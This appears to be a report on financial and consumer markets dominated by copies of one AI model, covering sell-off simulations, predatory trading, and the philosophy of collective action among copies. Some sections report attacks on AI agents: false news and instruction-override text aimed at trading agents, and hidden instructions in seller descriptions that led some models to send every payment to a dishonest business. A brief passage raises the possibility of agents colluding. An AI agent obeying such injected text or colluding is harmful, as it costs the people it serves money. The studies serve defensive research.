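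Ouyang and Sui also changed the prompt for every agent in a market. Instructions to focus on fundamental value and give less weight to recent prices made bubbles smaller, and instructions to follow the trend made them larger. A platform that serves many copies could therefore reduce bubbles by changing one prompt, but a badly written prompt would also affect every copy.

Prompts can also make copies differ. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, ran all the AI traders on GPT-4o and assigned them strategies. In one pair of markets, two agents had neutral instructions, two were optimists, two were speculators and two were market makers, who offer to both buy and sell. The share was worth $28. When the price started at $14, it rose towards $28, but when it started at $56, it was still far above $28 after 15 rounds. This may be because the agents included optimists but no pessimists,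 and because short selling was banned. The agents generally kept to their assigned strategies even when they lost money, whereas Gemini-3-Flash, which was told only to earn as much as possible, abandoned its forecast of 60 once that forecast stopped being profitable.

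## Investment advice to millions of clients from a few models

Outside the laboratory, people choose their own AI advisers. Robinhood (2026) limits each customer's agent, which can run on any model, to a separate account that holds only the money the customer deposits. When the service opened in May, agents could trade only shares, but the company planned to add event contracts, the bets offered on prediction markets. Robinhood does not supervise or audit the agents, and customers bear the risk of every order.

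Many investors already take advice from AI. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey in which 62% of 938 American investors said they used AI tools for investment decisions, and 22% said they used them for help with portfolio decisions. Much of the advice probably comes from a few companies. In September 2026 one provider had 80.5% of the world's chatbot usage, and three providers received 88% of what businesses spent on access to models. Neither figure measures investment advice.

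Financial firms are more cautious about letting AI act alone. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports an October survey of British financial firms by their regulators. Among firms that answered in full, 80% had agents that supported human decisions and 46% had agents that acted within set limits, but only 2% had given any agent broad autonomy. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) reports that large American banks were giving agents jobs in trading and wealth management by July. Yet in November, professional traders told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, that rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep people in the job for a while. These two reports are compatible because a trading desk does plenty of work besides deciding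 what to buy. For now, a market dominated by one model seems more likely to develop among private investors than among professionals.

### About two independent investors

Kohli simulated a stock market in which AI agents manage between 1% and 15% of all shares for thousands of clients. The market has 20 large American companies, whose underlying returns come from real data for 1990 to 2022. Every day each agent forms a view of the shares, works out a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. The agents follow fixed rules and do not run on language models, but Kohli set the similarity of their views to match measurements of real language models.

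An agent's view has a part common to all models, a part specific to its provider and a part that reflects the client's own circumstances. The correlation between two clients' views is then, on average,

ρ = (1 − h) × [ρ_x + (1 − ρ_x) × H],

where h is the share of the variance that comes from the client's circumstances, ρ_x is the correlation between different providers' models, and H is the chance that two clients picked at random use the same provider. Kohli took ρ_x = 0.48 from Ross and colleagues and H = 0.66 from chatbot usage, and set h at 0.4. That makes ρ about 0.49, so N_eff is about 2.0 however many clients there are.

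N_eff would be 1.7 if every client used the same provider, and only 3.5 if each used a different one. The result is much more sensitive to h, for which Kohli gives no source. Raising h from 0.2 to 0.9 raises N_eff from 1.5 to 12. In this formula, therefore, how much an adviser tailors its market views to each client matters more than the number of providers.

### How clients who disagree sell together

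In the simulation, having so few independent opinions in the market did not make sell-offs larger, because the agents' views were mostly about which shares to prefer. An agent that favours bank shares buys them and sells other shares, so its client's total holding of shares hardly changes.

Risk rules change the total. In Kohli's main version, half the agents follow a volatility target, which reduces a client's shareholding when prices swing more than the client can tolerate. Three in ten halve the shareholding if the client's wealth falls 15% below its peak.

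Suppose two clients each keep $60,000 of their $100,000 in shares, one mainly in banks and the other mainly in software companies. Their volatility targets allow this as long as the market's volatility is no more than 20% a year. If it doubles to 40%, each client may hold only half as much, so both sell $30,000 of shares. They still disagree about banks and software, but their agents measure risk in the same way and apply the same rule to it.

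Kohli's settings make the selling unusually synchronised because each client's limit is proportional to their normal shareholding. A cautious client with 30% in shares and a bold one with 90% therefore start to sell at about the same level of market volatility. Their sales lower prices and increase volatility, which can trigger more sales, much as portfolio insurance did in 1987.

If every 1% fall leads to sales that lower prices by a further κ%, an initial fall grows by a factor of 1/(1 − κ). A κ of 0.5 doubles the fall, and a κ of 0.8 multiplies it by five. In most of Kohli's runs κ stayed small, because in the model a sale four times as large moves the price only twice as far. Many studies of real trading support this square-root rule, but building it into the model makes runaway selling unlikely from the start.

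Kohli concludes that similar views lead to crowding in individual shares, while automatic risk rules cause sell-offs across the market. The evidence that similar views cause crowding is mixed. When agents bet more on their views, the most extreme five-day price moves they caused in single shares rose from 3.9% to 4.85%. But spreading these agents' clients evenly across ten providers reduced the moves by only 3%, which is within the margin of error. Giving more weight to each client's circumstances had a clearer effect and cut the part of the moves unrelated to the whole market by 15%.

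Real models from different companies may tend to recommend the same investments. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025), seven models all recommended Vanguard more often than any other mutual fund company. Its share of the recommendations ranged from 24% with Llama 3.1 to 90% with Gemini 1.5 Flash. A client who switched models would often have received the same advice. This is weak evidence that clients would crowd into the same individual shares, though, because Vanguard is best known for funds that spread money across a whole market.

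### One faulty update

The number of providers mattered a great deal when one of them made a mistake. Suppose a provider replaces its model overnight with a version that interprets ordinary news too pessimistically. No client asked for the change, but the next advice each of them gets comes from the new version. It recommends that they all own fewer shares, and this time their trades don't cancel out.

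Kohli simulated such mistakes by making agents too pessimistic for five days. The market fell by as much as 1.05% when the error affected a provider with 80% of the clients. The fall was 0.67% for a provider with 40% and 0.19% for one of ten equal providers. When the error reached every provider at once, as a false news report might, the market fell by 1.22% at today's concentration and 1.28% with ten equal providers.

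These figures also show that the earlier result depends on an assumption. Kohli's agents' everyday mistakes are mostly about how one share compares with another, and the agents misjudge the whole market together only when the experiment forces them to. If real copies regularly made the same mistake about the whole market, for instance by overestimating the chance of a recession, concentration could contribute to ordinary sell-offs as well.

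### More clients, and the crash of 2020

Sell-offs were larger when agents managed more of the market. Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading lowered prices in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The fall was at least 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Doubling the agents' share made the fall about 40% larger, close to what the square-root rule alone would predict.

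The agents' speed also mattered. Kohli compared them with an older kind of automated adviser that had identical views but reviewed each client once a month, on dates staggered across clients. The AI agents checked risk daily, traded immediately and heard from more clients after large market moves. Their worst sell-offs were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as the older advisers'. Yet the market's volatility rose only from 19.5% a year without agents to 19.7% when they held 15% of the market, so a regulator who watched only volatility would have missed the problem.

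To see what agents might do in a real crisis, Kohli added them to the actual share returns of seven past episodes. In 2020, the 20 companies' shares fell 39.7% from peak to trough. Agents holding 10% of the market would have deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points, to roughly 48%. In the slower decline of 2008, the same agents would have made the lowest point slightly higher, because they sold early and started buying again as volatility eased, before prices reached the bottom.

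Kohli notes that funds with up to $2 trillion already used some form of volatility management, so real prices in spring 2020 probably reflected selling of this kind. The replay adds a second group of sellers. If AI advisers instead replaced some of those funds, they would add less to the fall than the replay estimates.

### Remedies that change the rules

Kohli then tested ways to make sell-offs smaller. The table shows the results when agents hold 5% of the market. The last column shows the change in the guaranteed annual return that clients would value as much as their actual results.

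| Change | Effect on the worst sell-offs | Effect on clients, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% (±5) | +0.03 |
| Twice the weight on each client's circumstances | +6% (±3) | +0.41 |
| Large random changes to each agent's views | +12% (±4) | −2.26 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) | +0.40 |
| Different risk limits for different clients | −52% (±6) | −0.02 |
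| A cap on agents' trading when they rush to trade | −35% (±4) | 0.00 |
| The last three together | −63% (±4) | +0.36 |

Adding providers did not reduce market-wide sell-offs. Random changes to the agents' views were worse than useless, because clients paid for a lot of pointless trading. Raising the models' temperature had a similar drawback in tests by Begin and colleagues.

The three successful remedies changed how the agents acted on their opinions, but not the opinions themselves. Varying the limits worked best against volatility targets, and slower selling worked best against rules that respond to losses. Under 14 other sets of assumptions, the combined remedy still made the worst sell-offs 59 to 70% smaller. Its effect on clients varied widely in those tests and was never distinguishable from zero, so the 0.36-point gain in the main version may be accidental.

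A platform that serves many clients could easily introduce such changes by drawing each client's limit from a range instead of using one default. Slower selling may be harder to maintain because, although it helps clients when everyone does it, each client would do better in a crash by selling at once while the others waited. Kohli did not test whether clients would accept the delay.

### Assumptions behind the simulation

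Kohli is the simulation's only author. Its figures depend heavily on how many agents follow automatic selling rules, and nobody knows whether half of real AI-advised accounts will have a volatility target. One strategy Robinhood suggests to customers is buying shares that have fallen unusually far, and agents that did this would soften a sell-off. Kohli's agents, like the formulas of 1987, cannot take into account why prices are falling.

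The simulation represents everyone outside the AI accounts only as a formula for how far a sale moves the price. It has no professional traders who buy what the agents are selling, or who anticipate the sales and sell first. When Kohli assumed that other traders retreat sharply in a crisis, as some did in August 2007, one of three simulated markets collapsed completely. All three survived with the combined remedy in place. The size of a sell-off is therefore much less certain than the finding that varied rules make it smaller.

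### What regulators have said and done

The Bank of England has become more concerned as agents have spread. Jonathan Hall sits on its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. In a 2024 speech quoted in Pound Sterling Live's *Unstoppable in a Crisis*, he warned that trading agents could produce an "increasingly brittle and highly correlated financial market". He wanted firms to test such agents together in artificial markets before using them. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point, Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By November 2026 he was warning that agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski,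 2026).

Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, came closer to the subject of copies in her June speech *Agents of change*. She said that agents that respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis, but that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. The Bank of England is running simulated markets with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to learn which features of agents lead to herding. The project, called Logos, uses language models as portfolio managers, so it could test what Kohli's fixed rules leave out.

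Breeden raised two possible safeguards. Developers could write public aims, such as stability, into the agents' objectives. Authorities could have a kill switch that limits or stops trading across the market when faulty models cause a crash. Writing aims into a shared model carries the same risk as changing a shared prompt. A kill switch resembles Kohli's cap on agents' trading, but the cap only slows the agents down.

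The Financial Policy Committee judged in November that the most important parts of the financial system still made limited use of agents, Business Quarter reports. The committee wants safeguards to increase as agents gain authority. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the financial regulators of major economies, has drawn up 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly, in areas such as testing and management oversight. Firms apply such practices individually, so a thousand well-run firms could still rely on the same model.

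None of these measures would limit how many clients one provider may serve. Kohli's results suggest that such a limit would contain the damage from a faulty update but do little about ordinary sell-offs. They also suggest that regulators should watch what agents do as well as which models they use. Kohli's index combines the agents' total trading with public prices and an estimate of how far trades move prices. Across 240 simulated markets, it explained 56% of the variation in later sell-offs, while the concentration of providers explained none. Firms could supply the trading totals without revealing any client's trades. Real markets may differ from the simulated ones, so regulators would have to recalibrate the index before relying on it.

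Both the index and a kill switch depend on knowing which orders come from agents. Robinhood's separate accounts make that easy at one broker, and the committee noted that firms will have to establish which system placed an order, for whom and with what authority. But no such record exists when clients ask a chatbot what to do and then place the order themselves. If a million people took the same advice to sell, their orders would look like a million separate human decisions, and a switch that stopped only agents would not stop them.

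## Profiting from traders whose decisions can be predicted

A trader who wants to profit from clients of the same model doesn't need to know which orders are theirs, which regulators may be unable to tell. If most of the market follows a model that anyone can use, the trader can run a copy, show it the news that the others are about to read, and see what it recommends. The trader can also do this before there is any news, by asking the copy what a client should do if a company misses its forecast or the market falls 10%.

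An outsider can often predict a model's trades without understanding how it makes decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) warns that people may misread AI traders because nobody can translate their decision rules into human concepts. This is a serious problem when a trading firm keeps its model private, but when the model is on sale to everyone, an outsider can consult another copy, which will usually give much the same answer.

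### Trading ahead of the copies

Suppose 1,000 accounts run on copies of one model, and a company publishes results that will lead each copy to buy ten shares. A share costs $50, and the price rises by 10 cents for every 1,000 shares bought. If nobody anticipates the copies' orders, their 10,000 shares cost $505,000 in total, and the price rises from $50 to $51.

Now an outsider's copy recommends the share too, and the outsider buys 2,000 shares before the others act, paying $50.10 on average and raising the price to $50.20. The other copies' buying then raises it to $51.20, and the outsider sells at an average of $51.10, for a profit of $2,000 before fees. Those copies pay $507,000 in total, which is $2,000 more than they would have paid without the outsider, so their owners bear the whole cost, at $2 each. Everyone else in the market ends up with the same shares and money as if the outsider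 had stayed away.

In this example the outsider's profit is

k × q × Q,

where k is the rise in price per share bought, q is the number of shares the outsider buys, and Q is the copies' total order. Doubling the number of copies doubles the profit on the same 2,000 shares.

Traders have long profited from the predictable purchases of index funds, which have to buy whatever joins the index they follow. Standard & Poor's changed the S&P 500 without warning until 1989, when it began giving a week's notice. Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005), in *Predatory Trading*, cite evidence that a share's price jumped when its addition was announced, kept rising until the share joined the index, and then partly fell back.

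AI agents' orders may be almost as easy to foresee. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), all five of the models that were active traders bought shares with high news scores. Yet giving the agents another company's headlines did not measurably lower their returns. If real agents also buy on news without gaining from it, their orders are predictable and carry little information. An outsider may not need to be especially fast, either. In the memecoin trading that Barton and colleagues recorded, the largest rush of copies into one coin took up to an hour.

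### Forcing owners to sell

An outsider can also profit from traders who are forced to trade. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's main example, two large traders each own eight shares and can hold up to ten. The price is $116, and each share sold lowers it by $1. One trader gets into difficulty and has to sell everything, and the other knows it. The second trader wants to end up with ten shares, but does best by selling all eight alongside the first and buying back afterwards.

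| | Second trader waits, then buys | Second trader sells first |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price | $108 | $100 |
| Final price | $110 | $110 |
| What the first trader gets for eight shares | $896 | $864 |
| What the second trader spends, on balance, to own ten | $218 | $186 |

The first trader loses an extra $32, which the second trader gains. The long-term investors on the other side buy and later resell at the same prices, so they neither gain nor lose from the manoeuvre.

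Traders can sometimes force others to sell. Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe the "bear raids" before 1933, in which a ring of traders sold short a stock that others had bought with borrowed money. The falling price led lenders to demand more collateral, which forced the owners to sell and lowered the price further.

Large hedge funds keep their positions secret partly so that other traders can't exploit them in this way. An account that follows a popular AI model's default advice on when to sell has less protection, because anyone can ask the model for that advice. If an outsider's copy recommends selling once a share has fallen 10%, and the share is already down 9%, a modest sale by the outsider might trigger sales by the accounts that follow the advice. This tactic would not work if other traders had plenty of spare money, since in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's economic model they would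 then buy at once. Giving clients different selling thresholds, which made sell-offs smaller in Kohli's simulation, would also leave the outsider without a single threshold to aim for.

### False news for a shared reader

At 1:07 p.m. in New York on 23 April 2013, a false message on the Associated Press's Twitter account reported two explosions in the White House and an injury to President Obama. American share indexes fell 1% within minutes, and the S&P 500 briefly lost an estimated $136.5 billion in value, KQED reported. The news agency issued a denial at 1:12 (Associated Press, 2013), and prices quickly recovered. Investors who did not trade lost nothing, but those who sold during the dip lost money to the buyers. Anyone who knew that the message was false could have profited by buying from them.

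The traders in 2013 reacted together because they trusted the same source, not because they shared a language model. Copies of one model would also share a way of judging whether a story is credible.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested that judgement in about 10,000 decisions on 15 American shares. False news changed an agent's decision in 62% of trials, while text that tried to override the agent's instructions succeeded in only 14%. The difference makes sense, because an agent that trades on news is following its instructions when it acts on a false report. The main agent ran on the small GPT-4o mini, but larger models, including GPT-5, were also vulnerable to invented facts.

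Wang and Saxena argue that a single post could move thousands of agents in the same direction. They inferred this from testing agents separately and did not observe it in a market. Their inference is consistent with Ross and colleagues' experiment with false commentary, in which adding more traders who read the same comments increased the distortion. But Wang and Saxena also found that the effect of some false items depended heavily on what the agent had been about to do. Copies whose owners hold different shares and amounts of cash might therefore react differently to the same story.

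Traders who are deceived also don't always lose money. In one of their tests, agents that bought because of false good news finished ahead, on average, of agents that had read only real news, because the shares were rising. To profit reliably, the person who spread the story would also have to trade, which takes capital.

Cross-checking was the best defence that Wang and Saxena tried. When one agent compared separate assessments from several specialist agents before the trade, the success rate of false information fell from 75% to 9%. When the agents debated instead, the rate was 74%, apparently because the discussion turned the false story into a consensus. In *TradeTrap* (2025), coordinated fake news hurt the returns of a freely adapting agent but not those of an agent with a more fixed procedure. The second agent's decisions still followed the false stories, but its rules limited the damage.

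### Speculators that plan around followers

Some traders can mislead others without publishing anything, because their own orders change the price. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes simulations he ran with Winston Dou and Yan Ji. The speculators were programs that learned by trial and error which trades made money; they were not language models. Unlike simpler programs of this kind, they could plan for how their trades would affect later prices.

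The speculators received information about an asset's value and traded alongside followers, who buy when the price has risen. The speculators learned to buy more than the news justified when the value went up. This drew in the followers, and the speculators gradually sold to them as the price returned to the asset's value. If the value rises from $50 to $55, for instance, and followers pay an average of $58, they lose $3 a share once the price falls to $55.

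The strategy also works in reverse, with the price falling too far. According to *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), the speculators settle on the strategy when followers trade heavily. The model also includes arbitrageurs who could trade against the mispricing, but they have limited capital.

If a widely used model tended to chase trends, its copies would add many trend followers to the market at once, and speculators could use a copy to estimate how large a price rise would attract them. In Saxena and colleagues' experiment, Gemini-3-Flash earned more than the five trend-following Qwen agents by anticipating their forecasts, although the market had no buying or selling. The trend followers in Goldstein's simulations use a fixed rule, but a platform could weaken the tendency in its copies by telling them to focus on fundamental value. That instruction made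 bubbles smaller in Ouyang and Sui's markets.

### Bargaining with every buyer's agent

Predictable habits are also useful to sellers of ordinary goods. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft study, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated markets in which customers' agents order meals or hire contractors by dealing with competing businesses' agents. The customers' agents had instructions to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price.

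All the models favoured the first offer they received, accepting it 60 to 100% of the time. GPT-4.1, the model most willing to consider later offers, chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third contractor's 13% of the time. The order of search results mattered much less, and the leading models chose about evenly among three identical businesses in a list. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a business could gain more by answering faster than by improving what it sells.

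A seller gains more from a habit that all buyers' agents share than from one buyer's quirk, both because the habit affects more sales and because there are no other buyers to keep the price down. Suppose a restaurant charges $10 for a dish and one customer in a hundred accepts any first offer up to $12. If the restaurant raises its price to $12, it earns $2 more from that customer but loses the other 99, who compare prices. It therefore keeps the price at $10 for everyone. If all hundred accept the first offer, the restaurant that reaches them first can charge $12 without losing any customers.

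A restaurant that quotes each customer a different price could try to charge only a careless customer more, but it would have to identify that customer. When the carelessness comes from a model that all the customers share, the restaurant can discover it by testing its own copy and then exploit it with customers it has never met. Rival restaurants may spend much of the extra profit on replying faster, which does not benefit the customers.

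Some businesses in the simulation made false claims about themselves or their rivals, or hid instructions to customers' agents in their descriptions. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest business. A market of Sonnet copies would therefore be safer from these tactics than a mixture of the models, while a market of GPT-4o copies would be easy to exploit. But Sonnet 4.5 was not always a careful shopper, and in some conditions it accepted the first offer every time.

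A seller can also have a better negotiator. In Anthropic's Project Deal, agents running on the stronger Opus got better prices than agents running on Haiku, both as sellers and as buyers. The experiment measured bargaining skill and can't show whether Opus predicted what Haiku would do. But if all buyers used the same older model, a seller with a newer one might have a similar advantage over all of them.

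### What makes copies harder to exploit

Private context gives some protection. An outsider who doesn't know that the smelter's furnace has cracked can't predict that the smelter's copy will buy tin. A platform's secret instructions protect its clients less well, because an outsider can open an account there and receive the same advice.

Random differences between copies do little to protect the clients. Suppose that each of the 1,000 copies in the first example has a 60% chance of buying ten shares and a 40% chance of selling ten. A forecast of one copy's order is only slightly better than a coin toss. But if the copies decide independently, together they will buy 2,000 more shares than they sell, give or take about 310. An outsider who buys 2,000 shares in advance can still expect to make $400. Randomness would protect the clients only if it moved all the copies in the same direction, in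 a way that the outsider's copy did not reproduce.

Brunnermeier expects AI agents to find any hidden pattern in a central bank's decisions unless the decisions are truly random. He suggests making collusion between traders harder with random clearing times and frequent batch auctions, in which all orders that arrive within a short period trade at one price. Both would also make it harder to trade just ahead of the copies. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, holding one auction for everybody reduces how far a forced sale pushes the price below its final level.

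Exploitation should also fade if its victims learn. The agents in *Magentic Marketplace* could not learn from earlier purchases, so the simulation can't show how long their tendency to accept first offers would last. An owner who loses $2 on an order probably won't notice, but a platform with a thousand such orders might, and the developer could then correct the habit in every copy with one update.

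Competition between exploiters has mixed effects. When several traders prey on a forced sale, each wants to buy back before the others do, so the price falls less far. In another of Brunnermeier and Pedersen's examples, a third of the traders have to sell. By their formula, the price drops $3.33 below its final level if there are two predators, but only 26 cents if there are 18, although the same number of shares must be sold.

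The copies in the first example would benefit less from competition, because the outsiders can act before them. If enough outsiders foresee the order for 10,000 shares, the price reaches $51 before the copies start to buy. The copies then pay $51 for every share, $5,000 more in total than if nobody had foreseen the order. The outsiders share this $5,000, and most of it goes to those who bought first. The people who sold to the outsiders still receive $505,000.

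### When exploitation corrects the price

Trading ahead of somebody can make a price more or less accurate. *Do High Frequency Traders Anticipate Buying and Selling Pressure* explains that the effect depends on why the other trader is buying. If the copies are right that the share is worth $51, the outsider brings the price closer to that value sooner, though the copies' owners still pay more for their shares. If the share is worth only $50, the outsider's purchase pushes the price further from its true value.

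Another outsider might profit by trading against the same mistake. In *AI Herding, Retail Investors, and New Sources of Alpha*, Alsahli (2026) expects small investors who rely on similar models to be wrong at the same time, and sees an opportunity for professionals who question the models' conclusions. A professional who knows that the share is worth $50 can sell to the copies at $51 and wait for the price to fall. This trade pushes the price towards the share's value. Unlike trading ahead of the copies, which requires only another copy, it requires evidence that the copies lack.

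The economists Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea have argued that even a manipulator can make a prediction market more accurate. Somebody who buys Yes shares only to raise their price is like a noise trader to everyone else. Traders who suspect that a manipulator is present can expect to earn more from good information, so they do more research and bet more. Their bets can make the price more accurate by more than the manipulator distorts it.

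The argument relies on traders who can find out that the price is wrong. Adversaries made the price less accurate in Begin and colleagues' markets, where the honest traders were copies of one small model with no private information. The argument also assumes that the manipulator has to keep buying shares at a bad price. A manipulator could instead spread a false story, which costs almost nothing, and if the traders who might have corrected the price use the same model as everyone else, they may believe the story too.

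## Acting alike and acting together

In *Collective Intentions and Actions*, the philosopher Searle (1990) imagined a class of business graduates who have all learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand. Each believes that people help humanity most by pursuing their own interests, and each sets out to get rich for that reason. They share an aim and make similar choices. In another version, the graduates first make a pact to help humanity by each getting rich. Someone watching their careers might notice no difference between the two versions, but Searle held that only the graduates with the pact act together, because each of them gets rich as part of something that "we" are doing.

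Copies of one model resemble the graduates without a pact. Training gave them the same beliefs and habits, so a thousand of them may buy the same share on the same morning without any of them considering the others. To resemble the graduates with a pact, they would have to exchange something, such as messages agreeing that each will trade for profit to keep a price accurate. A shared prompt could also state that they had made such an agreement, which would be a stranger case because every copy would believe in a pact that was never made.

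Lawyers make a similar distinction in price-fixing cases. Charging the same price as a competitor is generally legal, but agreeing with the competitor to do so usually isn't.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* explains that the graduates were a counterexample to an earlier theory. Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller had tried to build group intentions out of ordinary ones. In their theory, a group intends to act together if each member intends to do their part, believes that the joint action can succeed, and believes that the members mutually believe this. The graduates without a pact seem to meet these conditions. *Collective Intentionality* (2013), in the same encyclopedia, has a simpler case. Two people may each intend to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow and know about the other's plan, but that alone doesn't mean they intend to visit it together. By the same reasoning,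 copies that all know they are about to buy the same share don't necessarily intend to buy it together.

### Two correlated trades

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, in a book that came out in 1956, proposed a rule for explaining coincidences. If two events happen together more often than chance would allow, and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. When two actors in a touring company fall ill on the same evening, they probably ate the same bad meal. Among people who ate that meal, one actor's illness gives no further information about the other's. In symbols, if A and B are the two events and C is the common cause,

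P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C),

even though P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B). The equation also has to hold when C is absent.

Suppose an observer doesn't know how a new model reacts to profit warnings. Training has made it buy after either 80% or 20% of them, and the observer considers these equally likely. The chance that two copies both buy is then (0.64 + 0.04)/2, or 34%, compared with 25% if their trades were unrelated. Seeing one copy buy raises the observer's estimate for the other from 50% to 68%. Once the observer learns from testing that the figure is 80%, one copy's purchase no longer changes the estimate for the other.

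In a real market, C has to include both the copies' training and the news they read. Some dependence may remain even then, because copies also react to prices that other copies have moved. In Begin and colleagues' experiment, errors were slightly more alike among copies that traded with one another than among copies that never interacted.

A group whose behavior has a common cause may still be acting together, though. For the graduates with the pact, the pact is the common cause. If one graduate abandoned his plan, those with the pact would have a reason to argue with him, help him or reconsider their own plans, while those without it could carry on as before. An experimenter could run a similar test on copies by replacing one copy's orders with random ones while holding the price and the news fixed. If training and news explain all of the correlation, the other copies will trade just as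 they did before.

### Interlocking plans

In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Michael Bratman (2008) describes two friends walking down Fifth Avenue with a stranger alongside. All three keep a similar pace, avoid bumping into one another and know they are doing so. Only the friends are walking together, which Bratman explains by their interlocking intentions. Each friend intends that they both walk, and intends this to come about partly through the other's intention. Two gangsters who each announce "we are going for a walk" and plan to drag the other along by force don't meet this condition.

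Bratman adds further conditions. Each friend intends their detailed plans to be compatible, is willing to give some help if the other needs it, and would drop the plan if the other did. They respond to each other as they walk, and all of this is common knowledge between them. He presents the full set of conditions as sufficient for acting together, but leaves open whether there are other ways to do it.

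A copy instructed to maximise its own profit treats other copies as the friends treat the stranger. It may anticipate their trades and adjust its own to them, but it has no reason to help them succeed. To meet Bratman's conditions, each copy would need a plan such as "we bring this price to fundamental value, partly through one another's efforts", and would have to act on it by passing on news or pointing out a mistake. Galanis's copies often withheld or misstated their information.

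Rivals can still act jointly. Legislators from opposing parties can pass a law together, each side for reasons the other rejects, so copies that work for competing owners could in principle share a narrower aim. Bratman identifies intentions largely by their role in planning, where they persist, rule out conflicting options and prompt further decisions about means. If that role is all an intention requires, a copy wouldn't need a human mind to have one, but its plan would last only as long as software kept putting it back into the context.

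### Joint commitment

Margaret Gilbert starts from what people who act together owe one another. If Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack gets so far ahead that Sue can't keep up, she is entitled to rebuke him. Gilbert traces this entitlement to a joint commitment. On her account, people enter a joint commitment by openly expressing that they are ready to do so, and none of them can cancel it without the others' agreement.

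Copies that trade anonymously, connected only by a price, can't form a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense, because having the same weights doesn't express anything to another copy. With a chat channel they could exchange the right words, but it is doubtful that the words would bind them, since any owner could switch off a copy or change its instructions without asking the other copies.

Bratman doubts that acting together requires such obligations. He suggests that two admirers of Ayn Rand could sing a duet after each has told the other that neither is obliged to continue. Gilbert replies to similar cases that the obligations still exist, but are of a special kind that doesn't depend on morality. If Bratman is right, copies that can't bind themselves could still act together, provided their plans interlocked.

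### "Whatever I choose, they choose"

People usually have to guess what others will do. A copy that knows it faces another copy can instead assume that the other will reach the same decision. Suppose two copies have the same good news about a share and nobody else has it. Each can buy gradually, which keeps the price low for longer, or buy everything at once. The table gives one copy's profit in thousands of dollars, with payoffs that *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) uses for a pair of fishermen.

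| | The other copy buys gradually | The other copy rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **This copy buys gradually** | 3 | 1 |
| **This copy rushes** | 4 | 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each copy earns $1,000 more by rushing, whatever the other does, but they earn $2,000 each if both rush, compared with $3,000 each if both buy gradually.

Douglas Hofstadter argued in the 1980s that ideal reasoners would escape the dilemma. They face the same problem and reason equally well, so they must arrive at the same answer. Each can ignore the outcomes in which they choose differently and compare the remaining two, where each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. Hofstadter called this superrationality. When he put a dilemma of this type to twenty friends, fourteen defected, which is equivalent to rushing.

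Copies have a better claim than Hofstadter's friends to be reasoning alike, but random sampling means that they may still differ. Let s be the chance that the two copies make the same choice. Someone who follows evidential decision theory treats their own choice as evidence about the other's and compares

buying gradually: 3s + 1(1 − s) = 1 + 2s
rushing: 2s + 4(1 − s) = 4 − 2s.

Buying gradually comes out ahead if s is above 75%. At 90%, it promises $2,800 and rushing promises $2,200.

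Followers of causal decision theory count only what a choice brings about. One copy's decision has no effect on the other's, so they treat the probability that the other buys gradually as a fixed value q. In thousands of dollars, buying gradually then earns 1 + 2q and rushing earns 2 + 2q, so rushing is better by $1,000 for every q. They can accept that pairs that cooperate end up richer than pairs that don't, but they argue that each member of a cooperating pair would have been even richer by rushing.

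The causal side has a further argument based on Reichenbach's rule, a version of what philosophers call the tickle defence. Suppose a copy knows that its model buys gradually in 80% of such cases. Given that fact, the two copies' choices are separate random draws, so its own choice is no evidence about the other's. Even a follower of evidential decision theory would then expect $2,600 from buying gradually and $3,600 from rushing. The case for cooperating therefore works only if a copy doesn't already know how its model tends to choose, and learns something about that by deciding.

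Functional decision theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, can also lead copies to cooperate. An agent that follows it chooses the answer that would be best for its decision procedure to give wherever that procedure is running. Two copies run the same procedure, so on this view they should both buy gradually, at least if random sampling rarely makes them choose differently.

### Prediction and team reasoning

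A copy that buys gradually for Hofstadter's reason does its part in an outcome that is good for both copies. According to Gold and Sugden, whether it has a collective intention depends on the question it set out to answer. In standard game theory each player asks "What should I do?", whereas members of a team ask "What should we do?", look for the combination of actions that best serves the team's goal, and then do their own part.

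A superrational copy pursues its own profit and uses its own choice to predict its partner's. In the dilemma, this leads to the same action as team reasoning, but the two lead to different actions when only one copy has a decision to make. Suppose a copy can give up $1,000 so that another copy gains $3,000. A team reasoner that aims to increase the team's total will give up the money, but a superrational copy will keep it because the other copy has no matching choice to predict.

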